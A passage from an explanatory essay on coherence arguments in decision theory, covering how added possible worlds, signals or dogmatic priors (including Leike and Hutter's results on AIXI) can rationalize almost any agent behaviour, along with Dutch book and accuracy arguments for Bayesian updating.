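The lemma does allow some wasteful actions. Battigalli's slides include an action that yields 4 in one world and 1 in the other, and a second action that yields 4 and 0 in the same worlds. The second action is never better than the first, but an agent certain of the world where both yield 4 loses nothing in expectation by taking it. To rule this out, the agent must be required to give every world on the list a positive probability.

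### One more possible world

The lemma is only as strict as the table. Set c back to 0.4, where no belief supports waiting, and add a third world in which only waiting pays:

| | First world | Second world | Third world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

The coin toss between Left and Right still beats Wait in the first two worlds, but in the third it yields 0 and Wait yields 1, so the toss no longer dominates Wait. Suppose the agent gives the third world probability q and divides the rest evenly between the other two. Waiting is then optimal if 0.4(1 − q) + q is at least 0.5(1 − q), which holds when q is at least 1/11, or about 9%. An agent that had ruled out the second world would need to give the third a probability of at least 37.5%.

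So whether it can be rational to wait depends on whether the third world belongs on the list, which the lemma does not determine. The combination lock is an extreme case of adding worlds in this way. For each policy, the observer adds a world in which only that policy is rewarded, and supposes that the agent believes in it.

Adding a possible world to an agent's beliefs makes its behaviour coherent, much as splitting an outcome in two did, but the added world is often harder to object to. An outcome like "home when the alternative was Rome" sounds contrived, but people do wait because something might turn up.

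### News along the way

Even with a fixed table, a sequence of actions is harder to fault than a single action, because the agent may learn something between actions. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (De Oliveira and Lamba, 2019) gives the example of a chief executive who can invest in a project in two rounds. Investing in both rounds pays 2 if conditions turn out good and −2 if they turn out bad. Investing once and pulling out pays −1 either way, and never investing pays 0. An executive who invests once and pulls out does worse than one who never invests, whatever the conditions, and critics might call that incompetent.

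But perhaps good early news made her 80% confident of good conditions, and she expected to learn the truth before the second round. Investing then had an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4. The later news was bad, so she cut her losses.

The taxi loop can arise in the same way without any belief in eccentrics. A traveller in San Francisco who is looking for work hears of a job in San Jose and pays $50 to get there. The job is gone, so the traveller pays another $50 to go to Berkeley, where someone has mentioned a second job. When that falls through, it pays $50 to return to San Francisco for a third job, which turns out not to exist. The traveller is $150 worse off than if it had stayed at home, although each ride was reasonable when it paid for it.

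De Oliveira and Lamba ask which sequences of actions no possible flow of information could justify. Their answer generalises the Wald–Pearce lemma. The critic now has to produce a rule for deviating instead of a mixture. The rule says what to do in place of each sequence of actions. It must make the agent better off in every world on the sequence being criticised, and never worse off on any other sequence. It also can't depend on what the agent will do later. This last condition protects the executive. At the first round, "invest, then pull out" and "invest, then invest again" look the same, so a rule that replaces one with staying out has to replace both, and she would then lose a payoff of 2 when conditions are good.

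Some sequences still fail the test. In another of their examples, a firm must bet on one of two technologies. The right one pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3. The firm can also postpone the bet, which multiplies its payoff by a discount factor below 1. Choosing at random now gives an expected payoff of 4, whichever technology is right, while waiting gives at most 5 times the discount factor. So if the factor is below 0.8, no information the firm could have expected to receive would justify the delay. Above 0.8, the delay makes sense if the firm started with even odds and expected to find out which technology was better.

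An observer who knows the payoffs can use this result without assuming anything about what the agent was told, but must also know which worlds the agent thought possible.

### Wald's complete class theorem

Yudkowsky cites a theorem of Wald's from the 1940s, the complete class theorem, in support of coherence. It concerns policies that respond to evidence, and it seems to deliver an agent's beliefs without assuming any. The finite version starts from four things:

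- a finite list of possible worlds
- finite sets of observations and actions
- the probability of each observation in each world
- the payoff of each action in each world

It scores a policy by its expected payoff in each world separately. A policy is then undominated exactly when it maximises expected payoff under some prior that gives every world a positive probability. (Policies may include random choices. With infinitely many worlds the theorem needs extra conditions, and some undominated policies are optimal only in the limit of a series of priors.)

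The traveller who wakes at an unmarked kerb can show what this rules out. Suppose it telephones for a taxi and has to say which city it is in, and the taxi comes only if it is right. As before, fog covers Berkeley on 60% of mornings and San Jose on 20%. These are its chances of getting a taxi under the four deterministic policies:

| Policy | If in Berkeley | If in San Jose |
|---|---|---|
| Always say Berkeley | 1 | 0 |
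| Always say San Jose | 0 | 1 |
| Say Berkeley in fog, San Jose if clear | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Say San Jose in fog, Berkeley if clear | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Under the last policy, the traveller names whichever city the evidence counts against. This policy does worse than the third in both cities, so no prior can justify it. The third policy is optimal for any prior probability of Berkeley between 1/4 and 2/3. Outside that range, the traveller should ignore the fog and always name the city it thinks more likely.

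But this depends on how often each city has fog. The theorem takes those frequencies as given, and the observer can choose only the prior. If the traveller believes the two frequencies are the other way round, so that San Jose is the foggy city, the backward policy is the right one. The theorem also starts with numerical payoffs and averages them within each world, so it assumes the utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern set out to derive.

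The theorem also does not exclude the combination lock. An observer can list 16,384 worlds, each with a lock that opens for a different policy. Every policy is then the best one in the world where it opens the lock, so none is dominated, and all of them are rational under the theorem.

### Perverse beliefs and perverse desires

Philosophers of mind met this problem when they asked what makes it true that someone believes one thing and wants another. Many hoped that the person's behaviour, in light of the evidence they receive, would settle this. David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that it can't, because a mistake about someone's beliefs can make up for a mistake about their desires.

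Williams (2016) illustrates the argument in *Representational scepticism* with a man called Karl, who sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end so that the notes will fly up and he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that Karl thinks he lives in an ordinary world and wants to be rich in it. Another explanation is that Karl thinks things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and that the world beyond is utterly different. He wants to be rich in a world like that, and doesn't care whether he is rich in an ordinary one. Either set of beliefs and desires would lead him to hit the seesaw.

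Lewis's general argument starts from any reasonable account of a person's probabilities and values that fits their behaviour. Two possible worlds are equivalent if the person receives the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. An ordinary world in which Karl gets the money is equivalent to a bubble world in which he gets it. Suppose Karl values the ordinary world at 10 and the bubble world at 0, and that their probabilities, given that he hits the seesaw, are 0.99 and 0.01. Hitting the seesaw then has an expected value of 9.9. If the two worlds swap both probabilities and values, so that the bubble world has 0.99 and 10, the expected value is still 9.9.

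No evidence can undo the swap, because Karl's evidence is by definition the same in both worlds. Williams proves formally that the original and the altered mind would make the same choices in every situation, including after Bayesian updating. The proof uses a decision theory in which the value of an act is the average value of the worlds where the agent performs it, weighted by their probability given the act. Williams notes that Lewis's sketch fails on the causal decision theory that Lewis preferred, and suggests ways to generalise the argument to avoid this kind of objection.

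Lewis starts with behaviour that already has a sensible explanation and shows that it also has perverse ones. The combination lock example instead starts with behaviour that may have no sensible explanation, and explains it by adding a belief while keeping the agent's desires fixed. An observer who accepted Lewis's argument could still hold that some behaviour is irrational on every interpretation. The lock example rules this out unless there is some limit on what the agent may believe.

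Stanley, in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, quotes Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definitions of belief and desire. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Since each definition relies on the other, an observer can change the belief and desire attributed to an agent together, without changing any of the agent's dispositions to act.

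Stalnaker limits which beliefs can be attributed to an agent by adding a causal condition. Under the best conditions, a person must be in the belief state only if what they believe is true, and because it is true. By that test, the traveller believes in the millionaire only if it is in a state that millionaires of this kind cause under those conditions. Its taxi rides alone don't show that it is in such a state.

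### Lewis's appeal to charity

Lewis's own remedy was a principle of charity. Among the interpretations that fit a person's behaviour, we should choose one that gives them attitudes "we would deem reasonable for one who has lived the life" they have lived. If someone has lived among deceivers, charity therefore requires us to attribute false beliefs to them. A traveller could reasonably believe in the millionaire after being handed convincing leaflets about him, but not without ever having heard of such a person.

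Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, finds three kinds of limit in Lewis's writings. There are limits on what a person can want for its own sake, and Lewis's example of an unintelligible desire is a basic craving for a saucer of mud. Other limits concern which hypotheses a person finds plausible before seeing any evidence. The last kind excludes gerrymandered contents, such as a wish for long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. The belief about the lock plainly breaks the limit on plausible hypotheses. (A preference for simple beliefs would also count against it.)

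All these limits are presumptions, and evidence can defeat them. Lewis gives the example of "quadding", which is like adding except that it gives the answer 5 when any of the numbers is large enough. If someone has only worked with small numbers, their behaviour doesn't show whether they intend to add or quadd. Lewis says we should presume that they intend to add, but that a person could intend to quadd if they decided to.

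Elliott also points out that Lewis thought our everyday understanding of one another predicts only a little rationality. Contrary to a common impression, Lewis did not want interpreters to make people out to be as rational as possible. An interpreter may therefore conclude that the traveller has ordinary beliefs, wants to keep its money and is making a mistake. Neither the Wald–Pearce lemma nor the complete class theorem could support that conclusion while the observer was free to add possible worlds.

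Charity lets behaviour count as wasteful again, but it means that coherence alone is not enough to predict behaviour. The prediction also depends on a judgement about which beliefs are reasonable, and Lewis based that judgement on what people take for granted about each other. It is much less clear what to take for granted about an AI system. If the system was trained in a simulator that refunded every round trip, it might be entirely reasonable for it to believe in refunds.

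## Does requiring Bayesian updating rule anything out?

So far, the observer has been free to attribute any beliefs to the agent without saying how those beliefs change. Requiring Bayesian updating after every observation does not, on its own, rule out any policy. It does rule out some behaviour if the observer also knows the payoffs of the agent's choices and what evidence the agent expected.

### Updating inside the combination lock

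The agent that believes in the combination lock already updates by Bayes' rule. To see this, suppose it is slightly less sure of itself. It gives 90% to the lock world and the other 10% to a world where the buttons do nothing and a coin toss decides the ending. The lights come from fair coin tosses in both worlds, so if the first light is red, the posterior probability of the lock is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

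The second and third lights also leave it at 0.9, because the lights carry no information about the lock. The agent still updates on them. Its probability for the sequence red, red, green rises from 1/8 to 1/4 after one red light and to 1/2 after two. Following the policy keeps expected utility at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and a single wrong press would cut it to 0.05.

A Bad ending would refute the belief in the lock, but it comes too late to affect any button press. An agent that played a hundred rounds and saw each result could learn from its failures. The observer would then have to attribute a different belief to it, such as a belief in one long lock that opens only after three hundred correct presses.

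### Posteriors must average to the prior

Now suppose the observer knows the payoffs and the possible signals. A prize is in the left box or the right box, and the agent may open one of them. The agent gives a probability of 0.3 to the prize being in the left box. Before choosing, it listens for a rattle, which it expects to hear with probability 0.25. A rattle would raise its probability for the left box to 0.9.

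This settles what silence must do. The probability that the prize is on the left and the agent hears a rattle is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The total for the left box is 0.3, which leaves 0.075 for "left and silence":

| | Prize on the left | Prize on the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rattle | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Silence | 0.075 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

After silence, the probability of the left box is therefore 0.075 / 0.75 = 0.1. In general,

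P(left) = the sum over all signals s of P(s) × P(left | s).

A Bayesian agent's possible posteriors average to its prior when weighted by how likely the agent thinks each signal is. Economists call this the martingale property. It means the agent can't expect evidence to raise or lower its probability on average, because an agent that expected this should already have changed its probability.

The agent therefore can't strictly prefer the right box beforehand and the left box after every signal. If both boxes pay the same, the agent prefers the left box only when it gives that box a probability above 0.5. If every posterior were above 0.5, the prior would be too, because it is an average of the posteriors, so the agent would already have preferred the left box. With unequal prizes the threshold changes, but the argument still holds because the expected advantage of one box over the other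 is also an average of its values after each signal. The argument does require the payoffs to stay the same. If the rattle meant that someone was adding money to the left box, the agent could reasonably change its mind.

An observer usually sees much less than this. Suppose an agent walks towards the right-hand box, hears a rattle and turns left. That is rational if the agent would have kept going had it heard nothing. To find a fault, the observer has to know what the agent would have done after the signal it didn't get. The toy theorem had the same problem when the observer saw only a single run.

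Even a long run of changes in one direction is weak evidence of irrationality, as *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) argues about forecasters whose probabilities climb steadily. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to a flood in the next thirty days, with each day equally likely. After one dry day, their probability should fall to 0.29 / 0.99, or about 29.3%, and it should keep falling every dry day. In most months, the probability will fall slightly every day. The chance of a flood, which would raise the probability straight to 100%, balances these small drops. That chance is 1% on the first day and slightly higher on each later day if no flood has happened yet.

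### What did the agent think it might see?

The averaging rule uses the agent's own probabilities for the signals, which an observer may not know. *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (Shmaya and Yariv, 2016) develops a theory of this problem as it arises in laboratory experiments. It points out that data from these experiments jointly test the theory of updating and the subjects' conjectures about how the experiment works. The paper shows that if nothing restricts those conjectures, any behaviour is consistent with Bayesian updating, including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or like clinging to an old belief.

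In a standard kind of experiment, the experimenter tosses a coin to choose between two bags, one with 70% red balls and one with 30%. A subject sees a red ball and reports a probability of 0.6 that it came from the mostly red bag. Bayes' rule gives 0.7, so she seems to react too little. But perhaps she thinks there is a 50% chance that the experimenter ignored the bag and picked a colour by tossing another coin. If so, she puts the chance of seeing red at 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 with the mostly red bag and 0.4 with the other one, and Bayes' rule gives her answer of 0.6.

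Bayesian updating becomes testable when the experimental procedure limits what subjects can conjecture. Shmaya and Yariv suggest that generating the information during the experiment may do this. For example, a subject who draws a ball herself has less reason to think that someone chose its colour.

How much becomes testable depends on the limit. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, compares three cases. He imagines an analyst who can read the beliefs of a large group of identical agents directly, before and after each receives a signal, which makes violations as easy to find as they could be. For a finite number of possibilities, his results come to this:

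| What the analyst assumes about the agents' expectations | What Bayesian updating then rules out |
|---|---|
| They have the right probabilities for the signals | Posteriors whose actual average across the group differs from the prior |
| They expect the signals that can really occur and no others, perhaps with the wrong probabilities | Priors that no weighted average of the posteriors can match, with some weight on each |
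| They may also expect signals that never come | Only giving a positive probability to something they had given probability 0 |

The middle row is Shmaya and Yariv's condition as Molavi restates it. For the two boxes, some signal must raise the probability of the left box and another must lower it, unless no signal changes it at all. With a prior of 0.3, posteriors of 0.9 and 0.2 are acceptable, because the agent may have given the rattle a probability of 1/7, but posteriors of 0.9 and 0.4 are not, because both are above the prior. The condition is mild enough that well-known models of overreaction, partisan bias and confirmation bias all meet it, as Bohren and Hauser (2024) note in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) also finds that a Bayesian account exists for any updating rule that responds in a minimal way to information.

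The last row removes nearly all the restrictions. In Molavi's example, all the agents start at 0.5 for some hypothesis. A quarter of them move up to 0.8 and the rest become certain that it is true. Nobody moves down, so it looks as though the group was bound to become more confident, which Bayes' rule doesn't allow. Molavi makes their beliefs satisfy the rule exactly by supposing that they had given a probability of 0.4375 to a third signal, which would have convinced them that the hypothesis was false. None of them received it, so they were badly wrong about what they would see.

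Adding a possible world excused the agent that waited. Adding a possible signal can likewise excuse the agent that prefers the right box beforehand but the left box after either a rattle or silence. If the rattle and the silence each raise the agent's probability for the left box from 0.3 to 0.6, the observer need only suppose that the agent gave a 50% chance to a third signal, perhaps a knock, that would have ruled out the left box.

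### Newer tests

Bohren and Hauser propose also asking for the agent's forecast of its own future beliefs, which must average to its prior. An agent that gives a claim probability 0.3 but expects to be at 0.6 whatever it hears contradicts itself, and adding an imaginary knock doesn't remove the contradiction unless the agent says it was expecting one. They prove that an updating rule and a forecast together fit exactly one Bayesian model if the forecast averages to the prior and the agent expects to reach exactly the beliefs its updating rule can produce. The second condition excludes Molavi's signals that never come.

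In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) instead argue that an analyst should need a plausible story about why the agent misread its evidence before explaining away a violation. They work out the implications of one such story, in which the agent trusts the stated experiment only to a degree τ and otherwise thinks that the signals come from some other source. The subject with the bags fits this description, with τ equal to 0.5 and a coin toss as the other source.

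Noor and Yang's explanation and full trust predict different answers when red balls are rare. Suppose the bags held 7% and 3% red balls instead of 70% and 30%. The ratio is the same, so someone who fully trusts the experiment should still answer 0.7 after seeing red. The suspicious subject now thinks that red had a chance of 0.285 with one bag and 0.265 with the other, so her answer drops to about 0.52. The rarer the signal, the more she suspects its source, just as an email from a colleague asking for money suggests a scam because colleagues rarely ask. Noor and Yang's theorem needs at least four possible states, but two bags are enough to show the effect. They show that an agent who meets all their conditions for Bayesian updating except the one that requires full trust is still Bayesian, with incomplete trust. They also report an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though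 they were not completely confident in the information structure.

A third approach specifies the kind of process the agent thinks it is watching. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2026), in *Forecasts and Conditionally I.I.D. Models*, ask when forecasts could come from Bayesian learning about a stable process, such as repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. For two tosses, there are two conditions. The agent must find heads-then-tails as likely as tails-then-heads, and seeing an outcome must make that outcome more likely next time. Someone who thinks tails is "due" after heads violates the second condition. But the same reasoning would be right for cards drawn from a small pack without replacement, so the violation shows only that the person is not a Bayesian who believes the process is stable.

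Each of these tests relies on something the observer can't get from behaviour alone: the agent's forecasts, a range of experiments whose stated odds are known, or a limit on the processes the agent considers possible.

### Does experience correct a bad prior?

None of this would matter much in the long run if agents that keep learning came to agree with each other and with the facts. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1962. It concerns two agents with different priors who watch the same endless stream of data. According to QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions*, if every event to which the first agent gives probability 0 also has probability 0 for the second, then the second agent is certain that their opinions will merge. This means that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event, however distant, shrinks towards zero.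 If the condition holds in both directions, both agents are certain of it. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) write in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* that the agents must agree on "what events are possible".

We can also treat the second agent's probabilities as the true ones. The theorem then implies that an agent will eventually predict well if it hasn't ruled out anything that could happen. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The agent thinks the coin's rate of heads is either 60% or 30%, and gives 60% a probability of 0.1. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 60%, and each tail multiplies them by 4/7. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds, which began at 1 to 9, are more than 20 million to 1.

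If the agent had considered only rates of 30% and 50%, it would have settled permanently on 50%. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) gives an example in which an agent whose model excludes the truth gets closer to the truth by breaking Bayes' rule than by following it.

The condition is strict enough to exclude an agent that spreads its prior evenly over every rate from 0 to 1, because that agent gives probability 0 to a rate of exactly 60%. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent, but its forecast for the next toss is still accurate. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, it gives heads a probability of 61/102, or 59.8%. *Compatible Measures and Merging* proves that forecasts of the near future can converge in many such cases without the full condition.

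### Beliefs about actions nobody tries

Blackwell and Dubins's agents only observe. An agent that acts also influences what it sees, and it can fully satisfy their condition while remaining wrong about the results of every action it hasn't taken. The agent that believes in the lock predicts the lights as well as anyone could, but it is wrong about what would happen if it pressed a different button, and it never presses one.

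Ordinary pessimism is not enough to produce this, because a patient Bayesian will often test an option that it expects to be worse. Suppose an agent can play one of two machines each day. Machine A always pays 0.5. Machine B pays either 0.9 every time or 0.1 every time, and the agent gives the higher payoff a probability of only 0.2. Trying B once has an expected payoff of 0.26, which is 0.24 less than A. But the agent will then know what B pays and can choose the better machine, which gives it an expected 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 on every later day. That is 0.08 more than A, so trying B is worthwhile if more than three days remain afterwards.

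The agent won't try machine B to learn about it if it thinks that doing so is dangerous. Suppose it also believes there is a 50% chance that trying B shuts down both machines for good before either pays anything. With n days left after today, trying B now has an expected total payout of 0.13 + 0.29n, while staying with A has 0.5 + 0.5n. Staying with A is better for every n, so the agent never tries B and never learns whether the danger was real.

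### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how far this can go. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of intelligence and that no computer could run. AIXI receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, updates by Bayes' rule, and chooses whatever maximises its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. It gives a positive prior probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, including random ones. (The class also contains some environments that a program can only approximate.) So AIXI isn't closed-minded in the ordinary sense, since its prior doesn't rule out any computable environment.

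Its prior depends on a choice of universal Turing machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure how simple an environment is. For an agent that only makes predictions, the choice is fairly harmless, because changing the language changes the limit on the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that no similar guarantee exists for an agent that acts.

Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, starts from any computable policy, any such open-minded prior, and a small number ε. It works as follows:

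1. Define a "hell" environment that behaves just as the original prior predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure it gives a reward of 0 for ever.
2. Mix the two, giving hell a share of 1/(1 + ε) and the original prior a share of ε/(1 + ε). The mixture still gives every computable environment a positive probability.
3. While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture assign the same probability to everything it sees. Bayes' rule therefore never changes their shares.
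4. On a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), even if the original prior promises perfect rewards from then on.

With ε at 0.05, the agent is about 95% sure that disobedience leads to hell, and no amount of experience gained while obeying will make it less sure. It will follow the policy as long as it expects the policy to be worth more than 0.05. Below that level, it may deviate because it has little left to lose. If the agent has a finite lifetime, one can choose ε small enough that this never happens, so any policy can be made uniquely optimal for the agent's whole lifetime.

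The policies that aren't ruled out can be very poor. Leike and Hutter mention an agent that earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and whose dogma is a policy that gets only every third digit right. The agent keeps following that policy, although guessing at random would get half the digits right. When choosing between slot machines, such an agent can stick to any machine that pays anything at all. In a Markov decision process, it can stay in any loop with a nonzero expected reward. A taxi traveller who sometimes found a coin on the seat could therefore ride in circles indefinitely.

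Meanwhile, the agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the true value. The beliefs it gets right are about the part of the world it sees.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for agents with a finite lifetime. It assigns equal probability to every possible code for scrambling the agent's actions, so on average no action makes any difference, and every policy is optimal under this same prior.

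### Every policy is undominated

A defender of coherence might give up on priors and require only that the agent's policy not be dominated, but this requirement rules out no policy over the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal over that class, meaning that no other policy dominates it. Their result doesn't depend on an observer listing one lock for each of 16,384 policies, as the earlier example did, which looks contrived.

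To prove this, suppose some rival policy dominates yours. The two policies must first act differently after some sequence of events. Some computable environment produces exactly that sequence, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes your policy's next action and 0 forever to any other agent. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment". Your policy beats the rival there, so the rival doesn't dominate it. Since the buddy environment is a POMDP with finitely many states, the result also holds for the much smaller class of such POMDPs. Including every reasonable-sounding environment makes the requirement that a policy not be dominated rule out less, because the class then contains environments that reward nonsensical policies.

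### Ways out

Leike and Hutter regard the programming languages behind their bad priors as unnatural, and suggest that their results could guide a search for better ones. But they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural programming language. One could require that a short program can translate the language into some standard one, but then the answer depends on which standard is chosen. A preference for simplicity would not exclude every dogma either. They estimate that the program needed to simulate the dogmatic language on an ordinary one is about as long as descriptions of the ordinary language, the policy and ε combined, and a policy like "do nothing" has a very short description.

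*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, generalizes the result. It takes any Bayesian mixture over the same class of environments, pairs each environment with a copy that sends disobedient agents to hell, and shifts most of the prior probability to the copies.

One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward. A hell that comes later can't deter it, and AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences with that short horizon. Experience also corrects the agent's beliefs if it considers only fully observed environments in which it can always get from any state to any other, and if it looks further and further ahead as time passes. It has no hell to fear in these environments because no mistake is permanent. But it isn't unreasonable to believe that some mistakes are permanent, and an agent that ruled this out would be reckless in most real buildings.

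The remaining remedy is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs recommend. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent, which adds exploration, eventually performs as well on average as the best policy still available to it, in every computable environment and whichever language defines its prior. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by entering a trap where its actions no longer matter. BayesExp must also take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, so it avoids depending on its prior only by sometimes not maximising expected utility.

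## Why should a realistic agent have Bayesian beliefs at all?

Bayesian updating rules out little by itself, but Yudkowsky argues that agents should have Bayesian beliefs because those with inconsistent beliefs lose money, much as those with circular preferences do. The betting arguments for this claim support some consistency, but they assume a lot about how the agent bets and plans, and no real agent has the computing power to be as consistent as the arguments require.

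### Betting on both sides

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. If it values bets by these probabilities, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets together cost $1.20 and pay exactly $1, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a "Dutch book".

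The argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, anyone whose betting odds break those laws is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that if the odds obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss.

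The agent could avoid the loss by refusing to bet. It could also profit, because it would sell each ticket for 60 cents, and a careless bookmaker who bought both would pay it $1.20 and collect $1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book. But an agent with consistent probabilities would also accept a guaranteed gain, so only the guaranteed loss sets the inconsistent agent apart. Perhaps the best reading, and the one closest to Ramsey's, is that the loss is a symptom of the agent's inconsistency. The agent considers each ticket fairly priced, although the pair is obviously overpriced.

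This reading still assumes that the agent puts a single price on every bet, at which it would buy or sell, and that it sets the price by expected value. Coherence arguments are supposed to show that agents maximise expected utility, so they can't start by assuming it. The Dutch book argument also doesn't determine which probabilities the agent should have. A traveller that is 99% sure the eccentric millionaire exists is safe from a Dutch book as long as it gives a probability of 1% to his not existing.

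### Betting before and after the evidence

David Lewis devised a similar argument for Bayesian updating, which Paul Teller first reported in 1973. Take the traveller at the unmarked kerb again. It gives fog a 40% chance, and by Bayes' rule fog should raise its probability for Berkeley from 50% to 75%. But suppose it plans to raise it only to 60%. Before it opens its eyes, a bookmaker sells it three bets at prices it considers fair:

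| Bet | Price |
|---|---|
| $100 if this is Berkeley and there is fog | $30 |
| $75 if there is no fog | $45 |
| $15 if there is fog | $6 |

The traveller has paid $81. If there is no fog, it collects $75 and loses $6. If there is fog, it collects $15 and still holds a ticket that pays $100 if this is Berkeley. It now gives Berkeley a probability of only 60%, so it is willing to sell that ticket back for $60. This brings the total it has collected to $75, so it again loses $6.

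The bookmaker needs to know the traveller's plan, but nothing about the weather. If the traveller had planned to go up to 90%, the bookmaker would have had to take the other side of every bet. If the traveller changes its mind and follows Bayes' rule, buying back the ticket costs $75 and the traveller ends up $9 ahead.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), used this requirement to argue that a rational agent need not be Bayesian. In his example, Peter adopts a rule that gives extra probability to hypotheses that explain the evidence well. After Peter sees a die with an unknown bias land on four aces in a row, Bayes' rule would give another ace a probability of 87%, but his rule gives it 90%. A friend who knows Peter's rule can win $71.72 from him for certain, and Peter could have worked that out himself. Van Fraassen concludes that anyone who commits to an updating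 rule in advance should commit to Bayes' rule. But he denies that a rational person has to commit to any rule. They may prefer to decide what to believe when the evidence arrives, in which case a bookmaker doesn't know which bets to sell them.

This escape may be of limited help to a computer program. Unless the program uses random numbers, its code determines what it will believe after every observation, so a bookmaker could find out by running a copy. But the program may be unable to predict itself. The bookmaker would then win by knowing something the program doesn't, which is weak evidence that the program's beliefs are inconsistent. Someone who had seen the weather forecast could also win money from the traveller, even if the traveller's beliefs were consistent.

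The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that Dutch book arguments for updating are invalid. In his view, their premise that a sure loss is irrational conflicts with the idea that an agent's new beliefs should depend only on its old beliefs and the evidence.

### Accuracy instead of money

In 2006 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an argument for Bayesian updating that needs no bookmaker. They asked which updating plan an agent should expect to make its beliefs most accurate. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, penalises a probability q by (1 − q)² if the claim is true and by q² if it is false. The traveller's prior gives Berkeley a probability of 75% if there is fog. Judged by that prior, a plan to move to q on seeing fog has an expected penalty in fog of

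0.75 × (1 − q)² + 0.25 × q² = 0.1875 + (0.75 − q)².

The expected penalty is smallest when q is 0.75, as Bayes' rule requires. Moving to 0.6 instead would raise it from 0.1875 to 0.21. Van Fraassen did the same calculation for Peter and got 0.1131 for Bayes' rule and 0.114 for the rule that rewards explanations. Greaves and Wallace proved a general version of this result for every measure of accuracy by which an agent always expects its own probabilities to do better than any others.

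The calculation relies on the agent's own prior, so an agent with a dogmatic prior can pass this test too. It is also unclear why an AI system would care about accuracy for its own sake. If the traveller only has to tell a taxi which city it is in, it will say Berkeley whether it assigns Berkeley a probability of 60% or 75%, so the error doesn't affect the outcome.

The accuracy and betting arguments also assume that an updating plan is deterministic. Pettigrew calls this assumption unwarranted in *A Note on Deterministic Updating and van Fraassen's symmetry argument for Conditionalization*. An agent might instead plan to toss a coin and adopt a credence of either 70% or 80% depending on the result.

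### An agent that remembers what it turned down

Even if all these arguments worked, they would apply only to beliefs. Elliott Thornley made this point in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems that supposedly show that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems and found none that shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they restrict only degrees of belief, so an agent with consistent probabilities could still have circular preferences among three cities. The complete class theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

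Thornley argues that the remaining arguments, money pumps, fail to establish completeness. He imagines an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An indifferent agent would prefer the egg if someone added a dollar to it, but Thornley's agent would still have no preference. He calls this lack of preference a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom forbids it.

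An agent with incomplete preferences could lose a dollar by swapping an egg and a dollar for an album, then swapping the album for the egg alone. Its preferences allow each swap but don't require it. Thornley therefore proposes a rule that the agent must never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent will refuse the egg alone after giving up the egg and the dollar. He argues that the rule protects the agent from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences. The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

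No utility function over the three outcomes fits the agent's choices. It sometimes gives up the egg and the dollar for the album, so the album must be worth at least as much as the two together. When it starts with the album, it sometimes swaps it for the egg alone, so the egg must be worth at least as much as the album. The egg alone would then be worth at least as much as the egg with the dollar, but the agent always prefers the egg with the dollar.

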